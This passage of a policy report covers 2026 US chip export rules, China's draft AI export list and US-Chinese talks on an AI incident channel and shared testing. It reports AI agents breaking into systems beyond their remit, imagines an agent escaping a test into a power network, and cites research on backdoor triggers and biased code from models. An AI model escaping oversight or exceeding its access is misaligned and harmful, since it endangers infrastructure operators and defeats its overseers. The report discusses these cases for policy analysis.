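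The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this renting and took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that they know gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same rule covers access by companies based in Macau, Russia, Iran and the other states under an American arms embargo, and by their subsidiaries anywhere. The bureau decides applications case by case. It says that Chinese companies could otherwise use the rented chips to train models that help with weapons and cyber-espionage.

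The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines how many calculations a chip can do with how precise they are. National Law Review calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 334 of the newer B200s, would exceed it. That is a small share of a large data centre, and an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the work between linked sites. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the operator must add its Chinese customers together. Five unrelated Chinese companies with 200 H100s each would be well over the limit if counted together, but under it if counted separately.

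The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a Malaysian data centre takes on a large Chinese customer next year, it will need a licence even though the chips never move. Centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027.

Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved organisations. The Commerce Department can add more countries, and it threatens import restrictions and a worse export status for those that tolerate evasion.

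BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. Its older opinions did not treat remote use as an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the still unpassed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The rule has a somewhat firmer legal basis than the June order because the chips are physical goods that were exported. Few data centre operators are likely to test BIS's authority in court while they need more chips.

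Malaysia's government has mostly accepted the rule. "We will comply", its second finance minister said in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The same article reports the bank CIMB's worst-case estimate that the curbs could cut Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. But complying requires details of the data centres' Chinese customers. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the trade ministry still had none, because operators had never had to disclose them and most had promised their clients confidentiality.

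On 1 December, Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he accepted an American condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia may go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But he refused to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

### Running safety tests under the chip rule

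Suppose Malaysia sets up an institute to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The limit of 758 chips does not apply to the institute's own work, because it is not a Chinese company. But its supplier needs a licence to send it even a few advanced chips, because the institute is not American. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy roughly 1,700 chips a year without a licence.

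A basic test needs far fewer chips than that. A model with two trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes if each weight is stored in one byte. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 25 could just hold the model and 32 would leave some room to run it. The licence is a bigger problem than the number of chips, because the institute may have to wait for it and the application may reveal to Washington what the institute plans to test. That could be awkward if the institute wants to examine an American model that its government is thinking of buying.

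It could instead rent chips from an American company's data centre in Malaysia, or from one inside the United States, which the rule doesn't cover. Both options are quicker than applying for a licence, but they give an American company, and indirectly the American government, the power to stop the tests. The president has also talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, though it is unclear what policy might follow.

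Joint tests with a Chinese developer would usually be small enough to stay under the limit. Tests above it would need a licence, because the main exception based on use covers only "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop. BIS decided that these systems do not threaten national security. It could make a similar exception for safety tests, with a cap on computing power and a ban on training. Anyone can propose one in comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

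### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries also proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six proposed bans and 17 proposed restrictions for the AI technologies.

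The bans would cover technology for generating malicious code with AI, AI agents built for highly sensitive systems such as national defence, and large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. The restrictions would cover the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

- it has at least two trillion parameters (another word for weights);
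- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it reaches a defined world-leading level of ability.

Core technology here includes the finished weights, intermediate versions saved during training, source code, the model's design, and methods for training it or running it faster. The draft names no models, but KSL, an American broadcaster, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models with more than two trillion parameters.

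Parameter count is a crude measure, since a smaller model with better training can beat a larger one. If it were the only test, a developer could avoid the rule by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. The other two conditions make that harder, but buyers will find the ability test hard to predict because the world's best models keep improving. The figure of 10²⁶ operations is the same as in the Biden administration's control on model weights.

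In IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry says that criminals or other hostile groups could use such technology against critical infrastructure, that AI must stay under human control, and that the list is not aimed at any country. Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted by KSL, sees the list as a response to Western countries' own rules on technological sovereignty. Both explanations may be right. A ban on exporting malicious-code generators is easy to defend on safety grounds, but the restriction on methods for running models faster looks more like an attempt to protect a commercial lead.

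Most ways of using a Chinese model abroad would remain unrestricted. The ministry says the restrictions would not cover customers who use a model through an app or a programming interface, or technology that is already public. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers would count as an export. A developer could get an automatic licence, nearly as soon as it files the form, to put the model on its own cloud servers abroad, release it as an open model, or share technology while helping to write international standards.

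This is roughly the reverse of the June order, which restricted hosted access. The Chinese draft makes more sense as a way to protect technology, but it also steers foreign customers towards hosted services, which the developer can switch off.

The draft could also hinder some defensive work. It would restrict certain technology for finding software flaws with AI, so a Chinese laboratory might need a licence to send a flaw-finding tool to a hospital network in Jakarta. Western governments made a similar mistake with intrusion software in 2013 and spent four years correcting it. The Chinese ministries could avoid some of these obstacles by exempting vulnerability reports and help with repairing flaws.

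The list was still a draft on 17 November, two days after the comment period closed. Since 16 October, however, Chinese companies have had to register before they export anything on it, including under deals they had begun but not finished. They must state the recipient, country, use and price, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). Beijing can see from the registrations which foreign customers rely on which models, though registering is not a request for permission.

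### American companies that use Chinese models

American companies now have to watch both governments. MacCarthy lists Airbnb, Perplexity, DoorDash and the legal software company Harvey among the users of Chinese models. Under the Chinese draft, they could keep using models they have already downloaded, because that technology is public. But an open release of a new version above the threshold would need a licence. The ministry promises to grant these licences automatically, though it could later change that policy. Companies that pay a Chinese developer for a private version, or for engineers to adapt a model, would face more risk, because these deals can involve technology that isn't public.

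The US government may act first. The Defense Department and other agencies already ban Chinese models from government systems, two House committees are investigating the risks, and MacCarthy thinks a wider American ban is coming unless policy changes. An American company that builds a safety filter on Qwen could therefore lose the right to use it in the United States, even with the weights on its own servers. China has told its users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying they have flaws that allow American surveillance.

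The two sets of controls can also combine in ways that perhaps neither government intended. A Chinese developer that serves foreign customers from rented chips in Singapore may need an American licence to continue, so an American rule could cut off a user in Manila from a Chinese model.

### A cyber agency in Malaysia

Suppose Malaysia's national cyber agency uses AI to search hospital software for flaws. It is choosing between a hosted American model, a Chinese open model it can download, and a more capable Chinese model that a developer would install on the agency's servers under a private contract. Both Chinese models have more than two trillion parameters. The table shows what the agency would lose under each government's rules.

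| | Hosted American model | Downloaded open model | Licensed local copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American order like that of June | The whole service, perhaps within hours | Nothing | Nothing |
| The November chip rule | Nothing directly | Easy purchase of new chips | Easy purchase of new chips |
| China's draft list, if adopted | Nothing | Later versions, if Beijing stops granting automatic licences | Possibly delivery itself, and later updates and engineers' help |

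The hosted model is the easiest option to start using, but the agency can also lose access to it most easily. If an order cuts off access while the agency is halfway through checking a hospital's software, it will still know about the flaws already found but can't use the model to check the repairs. The agency would benefit from saving the model's findings and test programs on its own computers as it works.

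The downloaded model keeps working whatever the American or Chinese government does, as long as the agency has chips. The agency can lawfully keep using its existing chips because it is not serving a Chinese company, but if a server fails, the supplier of the replacement needs an American licence. The agency also needs staff who can run the model and check it for hidden behaviour. The model is weaker than the best ones, and DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind them.

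The licensed copy offers the best local performance but requires the most permissions. The Chinese developer would have to register the deal now and would need a licence once the list takes effect. The developer could get that licence automatically by keeping the model on its own cloud servers in Malaysia, but the agency would then be using a hosted service again, this time a Chinese one. If the copy came from an American developer instead, the US government could stop the updates. Because American export rules apply to American technology abroad, it might also try to restrict how the agency uses the copy it already has.

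### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious protection is to use several suppliers that answer to different governments. The agency could use the American model every day and run the open one on a tenth of the work, so that staff would know how well it performs before they needed it. This would require a few servers and some duplicated effort, and would probably lead to an argument with both governments about the other's model. It would also let more outsiders see where the hospitals are weak, unless the agency ran the second model on its own machines.

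A local copy removes the danger of a sudden shutdown but makes mistakes much harder to correct. If a developer discovers that its model sometimes writes patches that fix one vulnerability and create another, it can repair a hosted model for everyone at once, as Anthropic did when it added a new classifier to Fable 5. With a licensed copy, the developer has to warn the agency, which must then install and test a new version. The developer of an open model may not know that the agency has it, and other people's modified versions will have the same fault. In every case, someone has to find the bad patches that the model has already written.

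The developer could build in a way to disable faulty copies of the model remotely, but its government could then order it to use the same switch for political reasons. Pakistan reportedly feared this about American weapon locks. The problem seems hard to solve technically, because any recall that the user can't refuse could also be used as a forced shutdown. A public agency would do better with a contract that requires the developer to report serious faults immediately and the agency to install the fix, or stop using the model, within a few days. The developer would have to trust the agency to comply, which seems reasonable for a hospital regulator in a friendly country but much less so for a customer who might want the dangerous version.

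Guaranteeing notice would be a smaller commitment. The November rule gave existing data centres 90 days, whereas Anthropic's customers had no warning in June. A developer can promise notice only for its own decisions, so the government would have to make the promise. Washington would certainly want an exception for emergencies, and it described the situation in June as one. A more realistic promise would cover only named hospitals, cyber agencies and testing institutes, leaving the government free to cut off everyone else immediately. Commerce made a similar distinction when it let trusted partners back in two weeks into the shutdown. If it had agreed on a list beforehand, those partners would not have had to lose access. However, an attacker who had broken into a listed agency's account would also keep access to the model.

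Several countries could also share a computing centre and run local models there. Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand might each find it hard to justify a few hundred chips for safety tests but could afford them together. They would still need American licences for the chips, unless an American company owned the centre. They might want to rent out spare capacity to cover the bills, but would need a licence for that too once Chinese companies had the use of 758 H100s. Sharing works worst in a crisis, because if attackers exploit a flaw in software that all three countries use, each will want the whole centre at once. The countries would have to agree beforehand on who goes first.

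## The American and Chinese governments' talks on testing and incidents in 2026

In autumn 2026 the American and Chinese governments were both tightening their controls on AI exports, but they agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. This is the firmest result of the year's talks, because both governments announced it in similar words. Most of the other reported results, including a plan to exchange methods for testing new models, are based on remarks by American officials.

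### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to cover ways of keeping advanced models away from "nonstate actors". China's commerce ministry announced a first dialogue on 24 September, after Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The same day, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that America's guardrail was the Justice Department.

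Two days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) has the Chinese version). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, but it describes no major breakthrough.

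On 10 November Bessent said the two sides "expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him separately as saying that they had agreed on the alert channel, so only the channel was a commitment. World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* points out that he did not promise any limits on AI development.

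Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump also raised farm exports, Iran and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, so they can't have spent long on test procedures. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The next day in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

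Bessent also said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he refers first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations, a much weaker promise. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report that compares Bessent's account with that of China's foreign ministry, notes that the ministry wrote only of preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control. The ministry mentioned no limits on military systems.

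| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Incident channel | Direct alerts about serious incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To guard against shared risks and misunderstandings | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | Not in the September announcement |
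| Military use | No major operation without a human involved | AI under human control, with no specific military limit |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump announced them without details | State media reported them as Trump's remark |

The names in the first row come from the White House, as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and from the Chinese foreign ministry. The names hardly matter, but the word "benefits" in the Chinese account may matter more because it gives Chinese delegates an opening to ask for technology that Washington wants to keep off the agenda.

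The American column relies heavily on interviews and speeches. The White House had not yet published its own account of the Shenzhen meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared that week. In late November, TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work or who would check compliance.

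Relations had also become more tense by then. On 30 November the American government warned companies that doing business in China could expose them to prosecution, seizure of assets and travel bans. The warning came two weeks before Trump was due to receive Xi in Miami, according to Mediafax's *Confiscări de active, urmăriri penale și interdicții de călătorie*. Going by what the two governments had said publicly, the testing exchange was still only expected in early December.

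### What an exchange of testing practice could contain

MacCarthy and Schonander would start with a short list of dangers: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable output that could cause a catastrophe in critical infrastructure. For each danger, the two sides could compare their pre-release tests, including red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures. They could also compare methods of keeping a model inside a safe environment. How much these exchanges would reveal depends on their level of detail.

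The least revealing exchange would cover which dangers each side tests for, when it tests for them, and who can stop a release. American companies already publish much of this in their safety frameworks. A Chinese regulator could still learn by asking how officials handle a borderline result, and the answer would reveal little about any model.

The two sides could then discuss how to run a test, including how many attempts to make. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability *p* on each attempt, testers who make *n* independent attempts will see at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, testers who try 10 times have about a 10 per cent chance of noticing the danger, while those who try 300 times have about a 95 per cent chance. "Our model failed the test" therefore means very little until both sides know how many times the testers tried. They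 would also need to know how much time and which tools the model had, and whether its safeguards were switched on, because a test with safeguards on mostly measures how well they block the model rather than what it can do.

Chinese engineers surely know the formula already. Discussing it would give both governments a common way to report results, so that each can understand what the other means by a safe model. Testers should be more careful about sharing elicitation techniques, since these can directly improve a rival's model.

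The exchange would begin to reveal capabilities once it covered results and thresholds. Even a change of procedure can be informative. If American testers said they had dropped the apprentice-level hacking tasks because every new model passed them, Chinese officials could infer roughly how good those models were without seeing a score. Bessent's words "before their release" make this more sensitive, because a rival who saw results for an unreleased model would learn about it weeks or months before the public did, while results for a model already on sale would reveal much less.

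The most detailed exchange would include the test questions, the correct answers and the model itself, and a rival could then train on the tests. No public announcement mentions an exemption from export rules for company engineers who take part, so the usual licence rules would presumably apply.

It would be sensible, at least at first, for the two governments to share their testing procedures but not their results for unreleased models. They could still practise comparing real results by each testing the same open-weight model. If the Chinese team found a dangerous ability that the American team had missed, both would learn that the Chinese procedure was better, without revealing anything about their own unreleased models.

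What the talks can achieve depends on who attends. The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration, to discuss AI. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander say the conversation drifted into politics and trade as a result, and they want both delegations to pair senior officials with specialists. The American delegation would have an added difficulty because most unpublished test methods belong to companies.

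### What an incident alert must carry

An alert is most clearly needed when an AI agent breaks into a system its developer never meant it to touch, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. The sites they hacked included an Australian government data portal. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a similar break-in was not a deliberate attack.

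Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and enters the network of a power company in Guangdong. The Chinese engineers see an intruder using American servers. An alert that says only "this is an accident" gives them no reason to believe it, and nothing to act on. A useful one would have to contain more, and each item has a price:

| Item in the alert | Why China needs it | What it reveals about the American side |
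|---|---|---|
| Time of entry and systems affected | To find the intruder in its own logs | How much the sender can see inside a Chinese network |
| Addresses and methods the agent is using | To block it | The developer's servers, and perhaps an unrepaired flaw |
| Whether the agent is still running and who can stop it | To decide whether to disconnect the network | How well the developer controls its models |
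| The task the agent was doing | To predict its next step | What the model can do and what the company is working on |
| A contact with authority to answer | To ask questions within minutes | Very little |

The second row also makes an alert believable, because a government that wanted to attack the power company would be unlikely to help it block the attack. This isn't proof, since an attacker could sacrifice one intruder to protect another, but it is much better evidence than an apology. The sender can leave out why the agent escaped, because the recipient doesn't need the cause to block the agent and could learn a good deal from a full failure analysis, as happened with the rocket reviews.

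A developer may need days to work out what its agent did, and a government that waits for a complete account will warn the other side too late. The two governments could agree that a first alert may be wrong and that the sender will correct it later. Otherwise lawyers on both sides will want to hold every message until someone has checked it.

The governments also have to define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' preview of the talks, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI, or a market crash, and who will answer on each side. If the definition is too broad, the people on duty will get so many messages that they start to ignore them. If it covers only national security, an incident at a power company might not count. It may also be unclear which channel to use, because an AI agent inside a military network is both an AI incident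 and a matter for the crisis communications that the two armed forces are developing.

Open-weight models make this harder. On the Trivium China Podcast, the consultancy Trivium estimates that roughly 70 per cent of derivative models on Hugging Face rely on Chinese base models. If a criminal in a third country alters a Chinese model and it attacks an American hospital, the developer may know nothing about it. Defining incidents by cross-border harm would work better than defining them by the model's origin, and whichever government noticed the attack first could send the alert.

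Kendra Schaefer, Trivium's head of technology policy research, doubts that China would share what happened after a major AI security incident, given its secrecy over COVID-19. Her objection is serious, and American companies also have reasons to delay bad news. The channel would still be useful when the victim has already noticed the intruder, because silence would no longer hide the incident and would only make it look deliberate. It would be least reliable for a failure that nobody abroad has detected.

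A warning also helps only if the recipient can respond. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that when his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead. The two governments could usefully discuss how defenders get emergency access to a capable model. The developers would also have to agree, and Anthropic has already refused a Chinese think tank's request for Mythos.

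### Whether to link safety to trade

Xi came to Washington in September wanting looser controls on chips, which Roytburg describes as one of Xi's main requests. Both sides are therefore tempted to trade safety for chips.

MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should not cover chip controls, Chinese access to American models, or pressure on China to stop releasing open models. Each side would share what it had learned without demanding a concession, following Matt Sheehan's idea of safety work in parallel. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter chip controls but would also keep them out of the safety talks. Unlike the Brookings pair, he would aim for agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. The analyst Paul Triolo would have the governments define red lines for matters such as hacking with AI and autonomous military escalation,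 a goal MacCarthy and Schonander consider too ambitious for now.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) call for a much larger deal, in which both countries slow the development of advanced AI. They argue that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling", or tighter restrictions on China, to obtain a mutual deal.

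These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different agreements. An incident channel benefits both countries on its own, so making it depend on a chip deal can only reduce the chance of getting it. Slowing down is a major sacrifice, and a government that believes it can win the race has little reason to do it without getting something in return. An agreement to slow down therefore probably requires some kind of bargain.

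The threat can produce a deal only if Beijing believes that Washington will relax the pressure afterwards, and many members of Congress want tougher controls whatever China does about safety. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and an economist quoted by CNA thought this left Trump less room to deliver what he promises. Analysts also told CNA that Beijing was ready to answer new American restrictions with its own.

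The events of autumn 2026 are weak evidence that safety cooperation can be kept separate from chip controls. Chip limits stayed in place after September, and the Commerce Department tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but China still agreed to the incident channel and the meeting went ahead. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". However, both governments gave up almost nothing by agreeing to these things. Nobody yet knows whether a more demanding promise would survive the next chip rule.

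### Whether export controls are a safety measure

Separating the two subjects is harder if export controls themselves make AI safer. Silicon Ranch's newsletter post *Export Controls Are AI Safety* argues that they do, because the risk of catastrophe grows as more people control powerful AI, and chip controls reduce that number. The post compares this to nuclear weapons, where governments try to stop new countries from getting the bomb and also cooperate on reactor safety and waste.

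The Silicon Ranch post was a reply to Zilan Qian, who had argued that Americans should stop calling export controls "AI safety". By Silicon Ranch's account, she thinks the label antagonises Chinese researchers and makes them less willing to listen on other safety questions. Silicon Ranch accepts much of this, admitting that controls create winners and losers and that someone in China has no reason to assume Americans should be in charge. But it argues that some organisations can work on controls while others, such as the research groups METR and Concordia, talk to Chinese developers.

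That reply works for research groups but not for governments, since China will deal with the same American administration on both subjects. The post also concedes that current models are well below the threshold for danger, a claim that looks dated after Mythos. It proposed, as a compromise, selling China no chips but allowing it broad, monitored use of chips in the cloud. The November rule on overseas data centres went in the opposite direction.

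Export controls may lower the risk of catastrophe and still make safety talks harder. The net effect depends on the size of each effect, which neither Silicon Ranch nor Qian has measured. The controls probably slow some dangerous work in China, but they have not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models and releasing the weights, after which no export rule can limit who uses the models.

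In a September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down for safety and said this would require cooperation with China, but he also urged Washington to keep restricting China's access to chips. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the state newspaper Global Times found the essay "packed with containment provisions". Beijing might have rejected a slowdown anyway, as Washington did, but Amodei's support for chip restrictions gave it an easy reason to do so.

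### Distrust on both sides

The main American objection to the talks is that neither government trusts the other or can verify what it hears. Washington accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from American models, so it has some reason to doubt that Chinese delegates would use what they learn only for safety. It also can't check whether Chinese laboratories ran the promised tests. The military understanding is even harder to verify, because nobody outside an army can see whether an officer approved a strike or only watched a screen while software chose the target. The governments haven't said whether a commander must confirm each attack or can approve a whole operation at once.

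This objection is strong against promises but weaker against methods and warnings. A Chinese laboratory that receives a test procedure can run it and see whether it finds anything, and the power company in Guangdong can check an alert against its own logs. MacCarthy and Schonander make a related point about a 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Each government already wanted that for its own reasons, so neither depended on the other's word. Statements like this don't restrain a government that changes its mind, and American planners shouldn't rely on them to do so.

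Many Chinese commentators distrust the talks for a different reason. Asia Times (2026) reports a view in Chinese state media that Washington asked for them because it feared losing its lead, and that it would keep tightening controls regardless. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan says that the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Pakistan's foreign minister made a similar complaint at the Security Council, warning that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

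Cui's description is accurate. Bessent said much the same when he called America's lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But China can accept an alert about a runaway agent without accepting the chip controls, and receiving one would not slow its developers. The suspicion is much more reasonable about a pacing deal, or about American pressure on open-weight models, which Chinese companies use to win customers abroad. Chinese negotiators could ask of any proposal whether Washington would still make it if China were ahead. Washington would clearly still propose an incident channel in that case, but it might not propose a limit on open models.

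Chinese opinion is also more varied than the state newspapers suggest. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence forum in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI, and a Fudan University assessment (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Schaefer thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. If she is right, American negotiators will get further with proposals about what both countries' models might do than with ones about how capable China's models may become.

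## Ways to share under control, compared

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but they have no settled way to share a test, a fix or a tool. People in both countries have proposed several ways, which differ mainly in how much control the supplier keeps. The recipient has good reason to refuse if the supplier keeps a lot of control.

### Publishing the research

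Both countries could publish what they learn. The fullest case for this is *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which the Center for American Progress, a liberal American think tank, released shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington. It asks the two governments to declare that the latest research on alignment and control should be public. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developer intended, and control means limiting the damage if it doesn't, for example by monitoring what an AI agent does.

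The think tank argues that better techniques of this kind give nobody a long-term advantage, and that keeping them secret makes it more likely that someone else builds a model nobody can control. It thinks Americans might gain from publishing even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could build the techniques into open-weight models that people use around the world. There is some evidence that those models need better safeguards. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites a risk evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused bioweapon requests less reliably than American models did.

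The claim about competitive advantage is too strong. A developer that fixes reward hacking gets a better coding product, and even six months of exclusive use may be worth a lot of money. The Center for American Progress limits its proposal to alignment and control and wants American companies to keep guarding their other technology, but it doesn't say who would decide which papers qualify. Publication is easiest to defend for methods that limit the damage a model can do without improving the model. For other methods, someone would first have to weigh the safety gain against the capability gain. Even a paper on monitoring can show an attacker what the monitor misses, so a developer might publish the design and keep the exact settings private.

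Open research was one of five results that the think tank wanted from the September talks. The others were a "red phone" for urgent concerns, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety groups, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The think tank also suggested opening the talks with a technical briefing on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, then taking questions from the Chinese side. The briefing would give away less than the rocket reviews of the 1990s did, because the Americans would be explaining their own failure rather than repairing a Chinese system. The governments announced a channel much like the red phone, but did not announce any commitment to publish research.

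### Sending findings and repairs

A developer can keep a flaw-finding model to itself and share only the flaws and the patches. Some of the best evidence on how this could go wrong comes from *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony given in April to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Lohn, who leads a team at Georgetown University that studies AI and cybersecurity, doesn't want to share with China at all, and his testimony mostly advises Congress on how to stop China from obtaining American AI.

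Lohn thinks writing patches is easier than getting them installed. Organisations install them slowly because some systems can't easily be restarted and a bad patch can crash a computer. Meanwhile, AI is shortening the time attackers need to turn a patch into an attack on whoever hasn't installed it. He warns that an American lead in finding flaws could therefore hand adversaries "a deluge of intrusion tools". Some software maintainers have already closed their bug bounty programmes because they could not handle all the reports, and Anthropic had not released its full list of flaws for much the same reason.

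People who find a software flaw usually give the company 90 days to fix it before they publish it. Suppose a Chinese company receives 300 reports at once and can repair ten flaws a week. After 90 days it has repaired about 130, and anyone can read about the 170 it hasn't fixed. Lohn suggests that the notice period should depend on the number of flaws, and that the finder may also have to write and properly test the patch.

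Both ideas would help even more with Chinese recipients, because China requires flaws to be reported to a government ministry within 48 hours, even if they haven't been repaired. A sensible supplier would send flaws in small batches, the most dangerous first, each with a tested repair. The recipient still couldn't direct the search, so a hospital worried about a particular machine would have to hope that the American developer thought to check it.

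### Lending the model to vetted users

Hosted access solves that problem because the recipient chooses what to examine. The developer would approve named organisations, cap their requests, keep logs, hide the model's intermediate steps, and perhaps accept only code that users can show they are responsible for. Lohn supports early access for defenders through programmes like Project Glasswing. He doesn't propose it for Chinese defenders, but the think tank representative in Singapore did.

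A cap would make large-scale distillation much slower. Ten users limited to 500 requests a day each would need almost nine years to make the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies. However, a laboratory could copy one narrow skill with far fewer exchanges.

The law offers the developer little protection if a user copies the model. Lohn says it is uncertain whether distillation breaks American laws on computer fraud, digital copyright or economic espionage, and he doubts that a Senate bill introduced in April has the "teeth" its title promises. The developer would mostly have to rely on its contract, which is hard to enforce against a company in Beijing. The American and Chinese governments also disagree about whether copying is wrong. According to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, China now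 argues that a ban on distillation is an unfair trading practice.

The recipient has to worry about sabotage. Lohn describes research in which as few as 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model. He also cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when told it was working for Tibetans or Uyghurs, and says that leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. A Chinese bank could reasonably wonder whether an American model's patches are safe. It could check them with a Chinese model, but that check might miss a well-hidden fault.

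### Comparing test methods, or testing together

The exchange of "best practices" that Bessent expects would cover testing procedures and would not require handing over a model. In a more ambitious request, 17 senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on how to develop, test and use the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

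The governments may not have much to exchange. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin) points out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The Commerce Department's testing centre has $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. In China, several ministries supervise AI instead of a single specialised agency. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that the country's self-described counterpart to the Western safety institutes was not set up to test models itself. In mid-2025 it mainly represented China abroad. Both delegations would probably have to get their best methods from companies, which may not want to share them.

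A third party could run the tests instead. MacCarthy wants a neutral organisation to write standards on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test models against these standards, including Chinese open-weight models, and certify the ones that pass. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face would have to check that foreign open models had American safety certification before hosting them. He suggests that China could adopt a similar system or "piggy-back" on the American one. A Chinese company would have trouble seeing the American system as neutral, since it would need an American certificate to reach American users.

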